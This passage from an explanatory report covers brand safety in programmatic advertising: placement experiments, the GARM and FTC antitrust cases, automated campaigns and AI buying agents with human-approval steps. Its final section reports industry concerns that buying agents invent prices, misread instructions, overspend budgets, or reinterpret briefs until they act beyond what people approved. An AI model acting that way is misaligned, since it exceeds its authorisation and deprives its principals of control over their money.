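The 2.8 figure deserves the least weight. CHEQ profits when advertisers worry about placements, and without a baseline the ratio does not show how many customers an advertiser might lose. eMarketer's *Offensive Content on Platforms Turns Off Consumers, Tarnishes Ads* warned that the result was self-reported. It also cited a survey by the advertising company AdColony in which 39 percent of respondents said such placements had no effect on their opinion of advertisers.

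### Beside hard news

The largest experiment, reported in Stagwell's *Future of News* (2024), tested advertisements beside ordinary journalism. The research firm HarrisX showed 49,990 American adults real advertisements for ten well-known brands, each beside one of eight kinds of news story. About 550 people saw each combination of brand and story type. They rated the brand on eight measures, including trustworthiness and intention to buy. For each measure, HarrisX calculated the share who chose one of the top two of four answers, then averaged the eight shares.

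| Story | Average of the eight measures |
|---|---|
| Biden | 65.9% |
| Middle East | 66.7% |
| Trump | 66.8% |
| Crime | 68.0% |
| Inflation | 68.6% |
| Business | 67.5% |
| Entertainment | 68.0% |
| Sport | 69.6% |

Stagwell classed the first five subjects as "not brand safe" and the last three as "brand safe". The two groups averaged 67.2 and 68.3 percent, and Stagwell concluded that advertising beside quality news is safe whatever the subject. The crime story's title included the words "subway shooting", which Stagwell says blocklists routinely catch.

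A gap of 1.1 points is small, but in a sample this large it is probably real. If the average behaved like a single yes-or-no answer, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 0.9 points. Without inflation, which scored higher than business news, the gap would be 1.5 points.

The averages also don't show that one group did react. Republicans gave brands 63.8 percent beside the Biden story and 69.7 percent beside sport. Stagwell headed its results for Democrats and independents "no brand safety issues" but gave the Republican results a neutral heading. An advertiser with mostly Republican customers might reasonably care about that six-point gap, though Republicans gave brands 68.5 percent beside the Trump story.

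Stagwell, an advertising group, describes HarrisX as "a Stagwell company" in *Future of News HarrisX Methodology* (2024). News publishers were partners in the project and supplied the stories. HarrisX's *The Future of News* says Stagwell launched the initiative to "debunk" marketers' assumptions about news, so the sponsor had a conclusion in mind before the study began. The groups for the eight subjects add up to 44,429 people. The remaining 5,561 participants would make a ninth group of similar size, possibly one that saw the advertisements without a story, but the published results do not include it.

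The same organisation produced two follow-ups. The Media Leader's *Advertising adjacent to quality news content is brand-safe regardless of topic* reports a British version with six advertisements. An article in the South China Morning Post describes the other, with 9,876 adults in Singapore, Hong Kong, Japan and Vietnam, and claims there was "unequivocally no difference". The American figures show a small difference, and the organisation has the same interest in the results of all three studies.

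Even so, the main finding is believable, because it agrees with what Grewal and colleagues found for the video about racism in medicine, and the two teams had opposite reasons for doing the research. Both found that serious subjects do a brand little or no harm. This strengthens the publishers' complaint that word lists keep advertisers away from articles that would hardly have hurt them. The HarrisX study doesn't show how appearing beside Combat 18 content affects a brand, because all its stories came from established publishers.

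### Hearing about it afterwards

Most people who knew about the 2017 placements had read about them rather than seen them. Grewal and colleagues compared the two experiences in a study of 351 participants, using the Nissan advertisement. One group saw it on Duke's video, another read a description of the incident without seeing that image, and a third saw only the advertisement. Ratings were about as low among those who read about the placement (3.73) as among those who saw it (3.70), compared with 4.58 for the third group.

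Ahmad, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *Companies inadvertently fund online misinformation despite consumer backlash*, tested what people would give up. They offered 4,039 American consumers a $25 gift card from one of six companies. After the participants had chosen, the researchers gave some of them information about advertising on websites that publish misinformation, and let everyone choose again. In the control group, 4 percent changed their choice. The information raised that share as follows:

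| What the participants learned | Increase in the share who switched |
|---|---|
| The chosen company's advertisements had recently appeared on misinformation sites | 13 points |
| The same, and that advertising platforms play a large part in placing them | 10 points |
| How all six companies ranked for advertising on such sites | 8 points |
| Only that advertising platforms place companies' advertisements there | 3 points |

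By their own valuations, participants who switched gave up an average of about $9.85 of the card's $25 value, which makes this better evidence than a rating on a seven-point scale. But about 83 percent of those in the first group kept their original card, and frequent customers were less likely to switch than occasional ones. The participants also learned the news just before choosing, with nothing to distract them, whereas a newspaper reader might not buy from the company until a month later.

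The number of people who hear about a placement matters more than how strongly each of them reacts. The invented campaign described earlier had 1,000 misplacements in 100 million impressions. If each one reached a different customer, and 13 percent of those customers made their next purchase elsewhere, the advertiser would lose 130 purchases. If a newspaper report reached a million customers and had the same effect, the advertiser would lose 130,000. Both figures are probably too high, for the reasons above, but the second would still be 1,000 times the first. Bellman and colleagues also suggested that any damage would come from journalists reporting that a brand had funded extremists, since few consumers would see the advertisement itself.

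Real incidents seem to have had a milder effect than the experiments suggest. Grewal and colleagues collected 6.7 million tweets naming 86 brands in the week before and the week after a publicised incident, and used software to score each tweet from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). The average score fell by 0.003 to 0.011 after an incident, depending on how many days they counted. The largest drop is about half a percent of the scale. A separate score for how much trust the tweets expressed also fell, but over the full seven days the change was no longer distinguishable from zero.

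Those averages include every tweet that named the brand, and most people tweeting about a phone company that week were presumably complaining about something else, so the averages could hide strong reactions from a few. The drop was larger for incidents involving hate speech than for those involving sexual material, and larger for service brands than for product brands. Over three days, the tone of tweets about product brands improved slightly. The researchers had no comparison group of unaffected brands, so they could not say how much of any change the incident had caused, and they call this part of their work descriptive.

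Advertisers can limit the damage by responding quickly. In another experiment by the same team, 559 people rated a brand after a bad placement. The average rating was 4.04 if the brand did not respond, 4.33 if it responded weeks later, 4.59 if it responded soon afterwards and 4.77 if it responded at once. A company can respond at once only if somebody there knows about the placement or believes a reporter who calls about it.

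Many companies do not know that their advertisements appear on misinformation sites. Ahmad and colleagues surveyed 442 managers and executives, and only 20 percent thought their own company's advertisements had recently appeared on such sites. Some managers asked for a check, and about 81 percent of their companies that appeared in the researchers' advertising data had advertised there. The managers who asked may not represent the rest, but the gap is wide. Advertising on misinformation sites was closely associated with automated buying. Among the 100 most active advertisers, about 80 percent of those that used advertising platforms in a given week appeared on misinformation sites that week, compared with 8 percent of those that did not.

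Only 41 percent of the managers believed that consumers react against such companies. The others were wrong about what consumers do when told, but may have been right about their own risk, since customers mostly do not find out. An advertiser that never checks its placements pays nothing extra until a journalist checks them, which weakens the case for paying staff to do it.

### Buying from fewer places

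An advertiser that wants to reduce the risk can buy from fewer sites, and it may lose little by doing so. In *The Risk of Programmatic Advertising*, Shehu, Abou Nabout and Clement (2021) compared advertisements on premium and lower-quality websites. Campaigns meant to produce clicks got fewer of them on the lower-quality sites, especially for premium brands. Campaigns meant to build a brand's image made people think worse of the advertisement and the brand on those sites, but only if the brand was premium. Site quality did not affect brand awareness.

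For a car maker like Mercedes, this is a reason to use an inclusion list that is unrelated to extremism. For a cheaper brand, the case depends on ad prices. Suppose a good site charges a CPM of $5 and two visitors in 1,000 click, while a poor one charges $2 and one in 1,000 clicks. A click then costs $2.50 on the good site and $2 on the poor one. Software with a target cost per click will move the money to the poor site, regardless of the effect on the brand's image.

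Some companies narrowed their buying drastically, as Procter & Gamble did when it returned to YouTube on a small fraction of its former channels. If a company's sales hold up after such a cut, the abandoned channels may have been worthless, but sales also depend on prices, the season, competitors and the company's other advertising, all of which can change in the same months. The marketing department that ordered the cut usually reports on it too, and can choose whether to judge the result by clicks, reach or sales.

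Even a proper experiment would have trouble finding the difference. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each of two groups is

n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²,

where p is the share who buy and d is the difference to detect. A test of this size has about an 80 percent chance of finding the difference if it exists. Suppose 1 percent of people would buy a product in a given month without seeing its advertisements, and 1.05 percent would buy after a broad campaign. Showing that the campaign works at all would take about 650,000 people in each group. Now suppose a narrower campaign loses a tenth of that effect, so that 1.045 percent buy. Telling the two campaigns apart would take about 66 million people in each group. A company that compares one quarter's sales with the last has no hope of seeing the loss, so its report that nothing changed would read the same whether or not the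 narrower campaign was worse.

The same uncertainty applies to the safety benefit. If the narrower list prevents a newspaper story that would otherwise appear once in ten years, nine years of steady sales cannot show that the list was worth the money.

Leaving a platform altogether is the most drastic cut. Ahmad and colleagues note that advertisers have left Facebook and Twitter as well as YouTube. Leaving protects the advertiser from the next report about that platform, but it does not necessarily cost the platform much, as Alphabet's 2017 results suggest.

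Consumers put little more pressure on the platforms. In the gift-card experiment, people who learned that platforms were largely responsible still abandoned the advertiser at a rate 10 percentage points above the control group's, instead of 13. They could not abandon the platform, because the six cards came from companies that advertised. The researchers also offered everyone a choice of online petitions. About 19 percent of people who had heard only about the platforms' role clicked on the petition asking platforms to block such placements, compared with 14 percent of the control group.

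## Shared brand-safety standards and the antitrust cases against them (2018–2026)

A platform rarely changes how it classifies content because one advertiser leaves. After 2017 the largest advertising agencies pressed together for such changes. They agreed on a description of content that no advertiser should fund, and asked platforms and verification companies to build it into their systems. In 2025 and 2026 the US government obtained antitrust orders that restrict this cooperation at all of these agencies.

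### Why the agencies wanted one rule

A stored safety label helps an agency only if the agency and the company that attached the label mean the same thing by it. Before 2018 the agencies had "separate views and vocabulary on harmful content", according to a passage quoted in the *Complaint* (2026) filed by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law. The FTC chose extracts from the agencies' emails and presentations to support its case, and no court has tested them.

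If six agencies each have their own categories and buy through a total of ten platforms and verification companies, matching each agency's terms to those of each platform or verification company takes 6 × 10 = 60 translations. With one shared set of categories, each of the 16 companies translates its terms once.

Platforms and verification companies could then label content by the shared definitions before any auction, and each advertiser would choose which labels to accept.

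### The floor and the tiers above it

In April 2018 WPP, Omnicom, Publicis, Interpublic, Dentsu and Havas, six holding companies that own most of the large agencies, formed the Advertiser Protection Bureau within the American Association of Advertising Agencies. By 2023 the six companies handled about $81 billion of the $155 billion in American media billings, or 52 percent.

That September the bureau published two documents. The Brand Safety Floor listed categories, including online piracy and spam, and described the content in each that was "not appropriate for any advertising support". The Brand Suitability Framework used the same categories but graded content as low, medium or high risk. Each advertiser decided how much risk to accept.

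One category was "debated sensitive social issues". The floor covered "insensitive, irresponsible and harmful treatment of debated social issues" that demeaned a group or incited greater conflict. Four invented pages about immigration might sort like this:

| Level | Page | Who might advertise there |
|---|---|---|
| Below the floor | A post that calls immigrants vermin and urges readers to drive them out | Nobody |
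| High risk | A one-sided polemic about immigration | Advertisers that accept almost any lawful content |
| Medium risk | Live coverage of a violent protest over immigration | Advertisers comfortable with hard news |
| Low risk | A guide to visa rules | Nearly everyone |

A word list could not distinguish the four pages, because "immigration" appears on all of them. Applying the floor requires judging whether the treatment is irresponsible, and two reviewers could easily disagree about the polemic. If they rated it high-risk, the page could still carry ads from willing advertisers, but a page below the floor is not supposed to carry any. Each verification company also applied the shared wording separately, and the companies' ratings of news articles still often conflict.

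### An alliance with the advertisers

The bureau represented only agencies and had little power over platforms. In July 2019 a participant from GroupM, WPP's media-buying business, compared it to "a police force, but with no laws to apply". In June 2019 the World Federation of Advertisers (WFA), which represents advertisers, set up the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM). Its founders included Mars, Procter & Gamble, Unilever and Vodafone, according to Engadget's *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute* (2026). All six agency groups also joined.

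The two bodies became partners, and in November 2019 the agencies gave GARM a list of what they wanted from platforms, including "absolute protection" from content below the floor. GARM published its own version of the floor and the tiers in September 2020.

A Publicis executive had proposed going further by having brand-safety staff at each agency alert the other agencies to content they should "avoid and blacklist". Agencies would then not have had to find every bad placement themselves. The six groups averaged about 9 percent of American billings each, so an alert from one could extend a decision from 9 percent of the market to 52 percent.

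An alert with that reach would be useful against a terrorist group's website, but it could also deprive a lawful political site of half its potential advertising on one employee's judgement. The FTC traced the proposal through emails to GARM's leader, but gave no example of an alert that led the agencies to drop a site.

### The misinformation category

In 2020 GroupM proposed adding misinformation to the floor. The agencies had trouble defining it, and a Publicis executive described "a ton of back and forth discussion". GARM did not add the category until June 2022.

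The FTC's most damaging evidence is that GARM's leader had a particular lawful publisher in mind when he proposed wording for a general rule. In November 2021 he suggested that the definition cover "willfully misleading" content, and told a GroupM executive that Breitbart's selective use of facts was an example of why the definition had to change.

The FTC also claims that conservative publishers suffered "dramatic declines" in advertising sales at about the same time, but gives no figures in its complaint. Some of the decline may have had other causes, since many companies had withdrawn from Breitbart before either the bureau or GARM existed.

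In early 2022 the agencies also told one another how they were buying ads. Interpublic said it was using NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, to avoid any source with a failing score. Publicis offered to share its own steps. These exchanges come closer to coordinated buying than the shared definitions do, although Interpublic described its own practice and did not ask for a promise in return.

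### X's lawsuit and the end of GARM

Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and renamed it X, and many advertisers left. Its advertising revenue was $1.076 billion in Twitter's last quarter as a public company and $367 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers*. That 66 percent fall is far worse than anything visible in YouTube's results after 2017. The figures do not show how much of the fall, if any, GARM caused.

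X sued the WFA and several of its members in a Texas federal court on 6 August 2024, accusing them of using GARM to organise an illegal boycott that withheld billions of dollars. The WFA closed GARM three days later, before any court had ruled on it. According to SHOOTonline, the WFA said that the allegations misconstrued GARM's purpose and had drained its resources.

American law generally leaves a company free to choose where it advertises. The Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute, forbids agreements between companies that restrain trade, so X had to claim that the advertisers had agreed with one another to leave. A private company that sues must also show "antitrust injury", meaning that its loss came from reduced competition, so losing customers is not enough by itself.

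On 26 March 2026 Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the case with prejudice, so X cannot file it again. MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit* reports that she concluded X's allegations would not establish an antitrust claim even if true. Lower revenue and forced price cuts did not count as antitrust harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform* (2026). X had not claimed that the boycott would help a rival to "corner the supply market for online advertising space", in the judge's words (quoted in LegalReader's *Federal Court Dismisses Twitter Lawsuit Against Jaded Advertisers*, 2026).

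X appealed. Yun (2026), in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*, argues that when buyers bargain jointly, the harm falls directly on the seller, whether or not a rival seller benefits. A seller can lose far more when several buyers leave together than when one leaves alone. In the earlier example of three close bids in a second-price auction, the seller lost only five cents per thousand impressions when the highest bidder left. If two more advertisers had bid CPMs of $3.00 and $2.90, and the top three bidders had left together, the price would have fallen from $5.91 to $2.91.

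But the seller would lose the same amount if those three advertisers read the same newspaper and left without speaking to one another. The size of the loss therefore cannot show whether they had an agreement, and only the agreement could be illegal.

The Justice Department also supported X on appeal, arguing that the judge had misapplied the test for antitrust injury (Koenig (2026), in *DOJ Backs X Corp.'s 5th Circ. Advertiser Boycott Appeal*). The American Antitrust Institute, which took neither side, asked the appeals court to keep the question of X's injury separate from whether the advertisers had broken the law.

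The advertisers' defenders think the case was misconceived. Verdict (2024), a legal commentary site, saw serious obstacles in antitrust doctrine and the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Techdirt argued that the companies were making ordinary business decisions. A company has no duty to keep buying advertising space beside posts it dislikes, even if other companies dislike them too.

The WFA settled with X on 29 July 2026 and promised not to restart GARM or form "a similar initiative" (WFA, 2026). The settlement did not end X's appeal against the individual advertisers. Mars, Nestlé and others told the appeals court that X had sued only because it lost customers to competitors, according to *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit* (Perlman, 4 November 2026).

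### The FTC's case against the agencies

X had sued as a seller that lost its buyers. The FTC alleged that the ad agencies had deprived their own clients of competition, and as a government body it did not have to prove antitrust injury the way a private company would.

As a condition of Omnicom's $13.5 billion purchase of Interpublic, the FTC barred Omnicom from denying advertising money to publishers because of their political or ideological viewpoint, except at the "express and individualized direction" of a client (FTC, 2025). The FTC made the order final in September 2025.

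On 15 April 2026 the FTC and eight states sued WPP's GroupM, Publicis and Dentsu, arguing that agencies should compete on how well they balance safety, reach and price. Omnicom had done so in late 2017, when it used a scorecard to weigh risk against cost for each client. The FTC said that after the agencies adopted a common minimum standard, none had to fear losing business to a rival with a looser or better-designed policy. As a result, it said, clients lost reach and choice, and publishers with unpopular views lost money.

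Some of the evidence supports this. In 2019 a Publicis executive wanted to keep the agency's brand-safety guidebook off its public website, unlike GroupM's, which suggests that the agencies saw brand safety as something to compete on. In 2021 the head of their trade association wrote that narrowing the choice of sites reduced an advertiser's reach and hurt journalists. Experiments since 2017 also suggest that appearing beside serious news does an advertiser little harm, so a client kept away from lawful commentary may be giving up cheap ad space without any benefit.

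The agencies had a reasonable defence, though they never argued it in court. A shared definition saves work, and a small advertiser could not have persuaded YouTube or Facebook to adopt its own. Clients still chose among sites above the floor. The complaint does not describe a client that asked to advertise on a site below the floor and was refused, or estimate what the common floor cost advertisers. The FTC itself accepts that advertisers have good reason to avoid pornography and terrorism.

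The antitrust case therefore looks strongest for misinformation and weakest for the content that caused the 2017 withdrawal. Six agencies that all refuse to buy space on an Islamic State video give up nothing their clients wanted, but if they all use the same definition of "willfully misleading" news, they may exclude sites that some clients would have been happy to use.

The agencies settled at once, and the judge signed GroupM's order on the day the FTC sued. GroupM neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC voted 1–0, with the second commissioner recused. On 30 June the FTC brought similar allegations against Havas, the last of the six groups, which also settled without admitting them. According to the FTC, the court has since approved the Havas order.

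### What the orders forbid

The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026) lasts ten years and applies to media buying in the United States. It forbids GroupM to agree with another agency to restrict business with a publisher over its news or its political or social commentary. It also lists three grounds on which GroupM may not steer clients' money by its own choice:

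- political or ideological viewpoint, including a judgement that news is "misinformation" or biased
- whether a publisher follows journalistic standards that an outside body has set
- commitment to diversity, equity and inclusion

GroupM may not use blocklists, inclusion lists or ratings based on these grounds unless a client expressly asks for them. A client may ask for a list on any ground, including politics, but GroupM must keep that list for that client alone.

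The ban on judging a publisher by outside journalistic standards probably matters most in practice. An agency can no longer apply a NewsGuard score to all its clients by default, though a client can still tell the agency to use it. GroupM's order permits lists "developed, acquired, or adopted" at a client's direction, while the FTC's *[Proposed] Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to Havas Media Group* (2026) mentions only lists "developed" that way. It is unclear whether the FTC meant anything by the difference.

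GroupM's order has no explicit exception for extremist views. A neo-Nazi group's website expresses a political viewpoint, so on a literal reading GroupM would need a client's instruction to avoid it on that ground. The FTC probably did not intend this, since its complaint gives terrorist recruitment as an example of what brand safety legitimately covers. A court also has to interpret the order in light of its purpose of protecting competition. An agency's lawyers may still prefer to have the instruction in writing.

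GroupM must pay a monitor for five years and report every year how many times each publisher appears on lists that clients requested for political reasons. Havas has a compliance officer instead of a monitor and must train its staff on the order every year. Proskauer, a law firm, calls the terms of the April settlements "unusually prescriptive".

### What a withdrawal like 2017's would look like now

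Suppose an American newspaper found household brands' advertisements beside extremist videos today. The orders would allow most of what individual companies did in 2017, but they would limit what agencies could do for all their clients at once:

| Response | Do the orders allow it? |
|---|---|
| An advertiser tells its agency to stop buying on the platform, for any reason | Yes |
| Hundreds of advertisers leave in the same week, each by its own decision | Yes, because the orders bind only the agencies |
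| An agency describes the reports to a client, and the client tells it to avoid the channels | Yes |
| The agency gives that client's list to a second client | No, if the list is based on viewpoint or another barred ground |
| The agency drops a publisher from every campaign because of its politics | No |
| The agency drops a publisher from every campaign because its traffic is fake | Yes |
| Two agencies agree to stop buying space beside a publisher's political commentary | No |

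Havas's order does not cover its foreign affiliates, so its British arm could still suspend spending for all its clients, as it did in March 2017. An American agency could probably pause spending on a platform because the platform's filters had failed, since a technical fault is not one of the barred grounds. It would take a greater risk if it cited the platform's tolerance of extremist politics.

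Asking each client would be safer. At half an hour each, calls to 200 clients would take 100 hours of work, which a large agency could finish in a day. The orders would slow such a withdrawal only a little. Many of the advertisers that left YouTube in 2017 were reacting to news reports and to one another's announcements, and the orders restrict neither. The orders also would not have prevented the Spanish companies from leaving TikTok in November 2026, even in the United States, because child abuse is not a political viewpoint.

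The bigger loss is in the routine work between scandals. If an agency shared one reviewed list of 1,000 sites among 400 clients, the $2,500 estimated earlier would come to $6.25 per client. If the list excludes sites for their politics or their journalism, the agency may no longer share it between clients, and 400 separate checks would cost $1 million. Clients can avoid most of that cost by buying the same ratings from a verification company, but each has to decide to do so. The Current concluded in an opinion article on the WFA's settlement that responsibility for brand safety was moving from industry consensus to individual advertisers. That suits a company like Procter & Gamble, which reviewed its own YouTube channels in 2018, but a small advertiser is unlikely to commission a list.

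## From settings to goals: automated campaigns and AI buying agents (2021–2026)

The FTC's orders make each client's instructions to its agency more important. Meanwhile, Google had been selling campaigns in which advertisers specify less. In Performance Max, launched in 2021, the advertiser states a goal, such as sales at an ad cost of $50 each, sets a budget and supplies text and pictures. Google's software chooses the audiences, bids and placements across search results, YouTube, Gmail, the display network and other Google services.

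The controllers that researchers tried on iPinYou's campaigns could move money between exchanges in search of cheap clicks. Performance Max also moves it between kinds of advertising, so the person who enters "$50" doesn't decide whether the next dollar buys a text ad beside search results or a video ad on YouTube. Advertisers can suggest "search themes", and PPC Land's *Google wraps up Performance Max feature rollouts in 2025* reports that Google doubled the limit to 50 for each group of ads. These themes are only hints, and the software can go beyond them.

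### Controls lost and regained

Search Engine Land traces Performance Max to Smart Shopping, a campaign type that Google promoted at its 2019 marketing event. Smart Shopping removed negative keywords, which keep an advertisement out of searches that contain them. It also removed reports on what people had searched for, where advertisements had run and how spending was split between Google's services. Google restored most of these controls, partly or fully, in Performance Max over about 18 months to the end of 2025.

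| Control or report | When Google added it to Performance Max |
|---|---|
| Negative keywords for each campaign | Rollout to all advertisers announced in January 2025 |
| Lists of negative keywords for use in several campaigns | August 2025 |
| Report on search terms | 2025 |
| Report on the performance of each channel | 2025 |
| Exclusion of chosen customer lists | 2026 |

Akabas (2025), a product director at Google Ads, gives the first date, and Swipe Insight's *Google Ads boosts Performance Max with new controls and reporting tools* (2025) gives the second. Google's *New Performance Max steering and reporting updates coming in 2026* confirms the rest. According to Optmyzr, which sells campaign-management software, Google first allowed 100 negative keywords per campaign and later 10,000.

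Most of these additions concern search. According to Google's *Unlock more visibility and control in Performance Max*, campaign-level negative keywords apply only to search and shopping ad space. If a car maker excludes "jihad", its advertisement would stay out of searches for the word but could still run on a YouTube video with "jihad" in the title. To prevent that, the car maker needs the account-wide exclusions and content settings that Google developed after 2017. The channel report is of little help because it gives a total for YouTube without listing individual videos.

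A channel report also makes it hard to judge whether money was well spent. Suppose a campaign spent $900 on search and made 30 sales, at $30 each, and spent $100 on YouTube and made two, at $50 each. Despite YouTube's higher cost per sale, the software was right to use it if another $100 of search advertising would have brought only one more sale. For this reason, Google warns advertisers that a channel's average return is an incomplete measure of its performance. The warning is sound, but advertisers are still left comparing averages, and they cannot check the predictions the software acts on.

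Google has also made more automation the default. In September 2026, it will start automatically upgrading advertisers from three older settings to AI Max, a newer package of automated search features, according to Google's *About reporting in AI Max for Search campaigns*.

### Agents that buy whole campaigns

An AI buying agent is software, usually built on a language model, that carries out the steps of an ad purchase from a written brief. Amazon and Google both released agentic advertising tools in the same week of November 2025, according to PPC Land. Davies Meyer's *Agentic Ad Buying via MCP*, an agency's guide, describes a connection that lets agents create campaigns on X, move budgets and fetch reports. The guide also mentions marketing agents that Salesforce added to its Agentforce product in August 2026.

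In October 2025, companies including the supply-side platform PubMatic and the advertising technology firm Scope3 published the Ad Context Protocol (AdCP), a common message format meant to let agents from different companies deal with one another. It uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard from the AI company Anthropic for connecting language models to other software, according to MediaPost's *Supply-Side Consortium Unveils Agentic Ad Protocol, Invites Ad Industry To Join*.

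Marketing Brew's *Ad-tech companies are looking to standardize agentic AI media buying* (2025) describes AdCP as a way to buy without an auction for each impression, but vastlint's *What is AdCP, and where does VAST fit?* says it passes individual impressions to OpenRTB auctions. Both are possible because AdCP lets sellers offer either a fixed price or an auction, according to its documentation. A fixed-price order looks much like the old insertion order, since it names the product, price, budget and dates.

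### One purchase, step by step

Suppose the car maker's agency gives an agent $50,000 to spend on video. The times below come from the protocol's documentation, and the last column shows where a person can step in.

| Step | Software's time | Who can approve |
|---|---|---|
| The agency registers a plan with a budget, channels and policies | About 1 second | The advertiser, before the agent starts |
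| Governance software checks the agent's intention against the plan | 1–5 seconds | A person, if the plan requires review |
| The buyer's agent sends a brief and the seller's agent returns products | About 60 seconds | The agency, which can choose among the products |
| Governance software checks the proposed order | 1–5 seconds | A person, if the plan requires review |
| The buyer's agent places the order | Minutes to days | The publisher |
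| The buyer's agent uploads the advertisement | Minutes to days | The advertiser beforehand, then the publisher |
| An auction or the publisher's ad server fills each impression | Milliseconds | Nobody |
| The agency requests delivery figures and a content check | 10–60 seconds each | Nobody, since the advertisement has already run |

The plan has a setting called `human_review_required`. According to *adcp* (2026), a software library for the protocol, the setting must be on for advertising that involves housing, lending, employment or pharmaceuticals, or that falls into the EU AI Act's high-risk categories. It can be off for most car advertising. The sample plan in AdCP's governance documentation authorises $500,000 with the setting off.

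In that case the governance software returns "approved", "denied" or "conditions" without human review, and "approved" means only that the order fits the plan. This is still a useful control, because if the agent has committed $150,000 of the $500,000, the software has a record outside the agent that $350,000 remains. The seller must also run its own check before accepting the order. But the protocol's designers still label this part experimental, and sellers don't have to take part.

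Publishers can insist on approving orders themselves. At AdCP's launch, engineers demonstrated a live purchase that a person approved. Ad Tech Explained's *Making the Case for Agentic AI Media Buying* describes the same arrangement, in which the seller's software creates the campaign only after that approval. Fluency, an advertising software company, claims that another purchase on 16 October 2025 used real money "without human intervention". The claim is plausible because the protocol does not require every seller to get a person's approval.

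### A day to decide

IAB Tech Lab has published a sample seller's agent, and its *Approval & Human-in-the-Loop* shows what a publisher's employee would see. In the example, the agent recommends accepting an order for 5 million impressions at a CPM of $32.50, worth $162,500 in total. The car maker's agency bought the same number of impressions on the newspaper's motoring pages with one signature. Ten minutes of review at $15 an hour would cost $2.50, less than 0.002 percent of the order's value.

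The employee can approve, reject or change the terms. A request expires after 24 hours by default, so one that arrives at five on a Friday afternoon will expire before anyone returns on Monday. If the publisher hasn't switched on the approval step, the software applies the agent's recommendation automatically. A separate approval before an order goes live is planned but not yet available.

Dappier's *Sales Agent MCP* describes an agent that completes every purchase immediately, without holding any for approval. It also explains how a buyer's agent can buy the same campaign twice. Each order carries a code, and if the buyer's agent gets no reply and repeats the order with the same code within 24 hours, the seller recognises the repeat. If the buyer's agent uses a new code, the seller treats the repeat as a valid new order and creates a second campaign, so a $10,000 purchase becomes $20,000.

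Advertisements often face a separate review. According to Google's *Learn the ad approval process*, Google's review usually takes a couple of hours, and an edited advertisement can't run again until Google re-approves it. An agent that rewrites an advertisement therefore has to wait as well.

### What the approval covers

A person who approves an AdCP order approves a product, such as "premium video", rather than each programme or page. The buyer can attach an inclusion list, and the protocol can return the sites on it for someone to review. But the list can also include filters, such as "news sites in Britain", so the matching sites may change after the review.

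The protocol also lets an advertiser test its content rules before a campaign by submitting sample pages with the answers it expects. These tests could measure the filter's miss rate, which advertisers lacked in 2017. If a person collected 300 unsuitable pages and the filter caught them all, its miss rate on similar pages would probably be below 1 percent. At five seconds a page, labelling them would take 25 minutes and cost $6.25 at $15 an hour, although finding 300 realistic examples would take longer. In the documentation's example test for a car maker, the filter should block the headline "Car crash injures three people".

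An agent can also infer content rules from a description of the brand. An agency bound by the FTC's orders should be careful with this feature, because a rule the software infers about a publisher's politics is probably not an "express" instruction from the client.

### Agents inside the auction

IAB Tech Lab's Agentic RTB Framework uses the word "agent" for much faster programs. Normally, an exchange that needs a fraud check or a price estimate from another company sends a message across the internet and waits for a reply. Under the framework, the other company packages its program as a container, a sealed unit of software, which the exchange runs in its own data centre. According to PPC Land, version 1.0 was finalised on 12 August 2026, after a public draft in November 2025.

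During an auction, the exchange sends the container part of the bid request and a deadline in milliseconds. The container replies with proposed changes, such as adding an audience label, removing a private deal or raising a minimum price. The exchange accepts or rejects each change separately and doesn't have to report which ones it accepted. If a container proposes replacing one private deal with another, for example, the exchange could remove the first without adding the second. The specification doesn't require anyone to check that the altered request still makes sense.

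IAB Tech Lab claims a large gain in speed, which reports put at 80 percent (MarTech's *IAB Tech Lab unveils Agentic RTB Framework*) or 90 percent (PPC Land). Neither figure is an independent measurement. The time saved can be used for better predictions, but it is too short for a person to use. The sealed container also makes later checks harder, because it is designed so that neither company can look inside, and the exchange doesn't have to record its rejections for the other side.

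IAB UK's *Is the future agentic?*, published while the framework was still a draft, advised that it was "time to learn, not yet time to implement widely". Digiday's *Agentic advertising is closer than you think and further than you hope* reported that advertisers and sellers had not broadly adopted either the framework or AdCP. Some companies have started. In April 2026, Bedrock Platform, a DSP, ran its whole bidder inside Index Exchange's auction, where it had less than five milliseconds to respond.

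### How much people use them, and what goes wrong

The best figures on the use of AI agents come from a small 2026 survey by IAB Europe, which Digiday's *AI is changing programmatic buying faster than who controls it* summarises. Of the 50 respondents, 86 percent used AI for marketing. Only 29 answered a question about particular tasks, and 11 of them (38 percent) chose agentic buying and selling. Even if those 29 were a random sample of the industry, the true share could be anywhere from about a quarter to more than half.

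Of the 47 respondents who answered a question about autonomy, 36 either had no agent in everyday use or had one that people directed or planned with. That suggests most agents still work under close supervision. Preparation for greater autonomy is patchy. In the full sample, 78 percent could name someone responsible for AI, but only 48 percent had guidelines for using it in marketing. Fewer than a quarter of the organisations that offered training covered how to check an agent's actions and when to step in.

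There is less evidence on errors. At a conference in May 2026, agency executives described agents that had invented CPMs or misread apparently clear instructions, according to Digiday (2026). An agent that enters a CPM of $32.50 instead of $3.25 would turn a $16,250 purchase of 5 million impressions into one of $162,500. But the executives gave no count of such mistakes, so agents can't be compared with people, who also mistype prices. IAB Tech Lab changed its software to address invented prices, as the title of PPC Land's *AAMP 2.3 blocks AI agents from inventing ad prices* indicates.

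Henry Webster of the agency KSM Media told the same conference that he understood the fear that an agent might spend a quarter's budget in a weekend. Another participant, quoted anonymously in Digiday's *Marketers put up guardrails as AI agents reshape programmatic buying*, said that an agent can reinterpret its instructions as it accumulates data. If so, a month later the agent may be doing things that the person who approved the original brief never approved.

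Advertisers and agencies have responded with rules of their own:

| Company | Stated rule |
|---|---|
| Bayer | Spending caps, and a person signs off on any change an agent recommends |
| OMD, an Omnicom agency | A person signs off on agents' changes to campaigns |
| WPP Media, formerly GroupM | A person takes part in every task, according to its head of biddable strategy, Elizabeth Harden |

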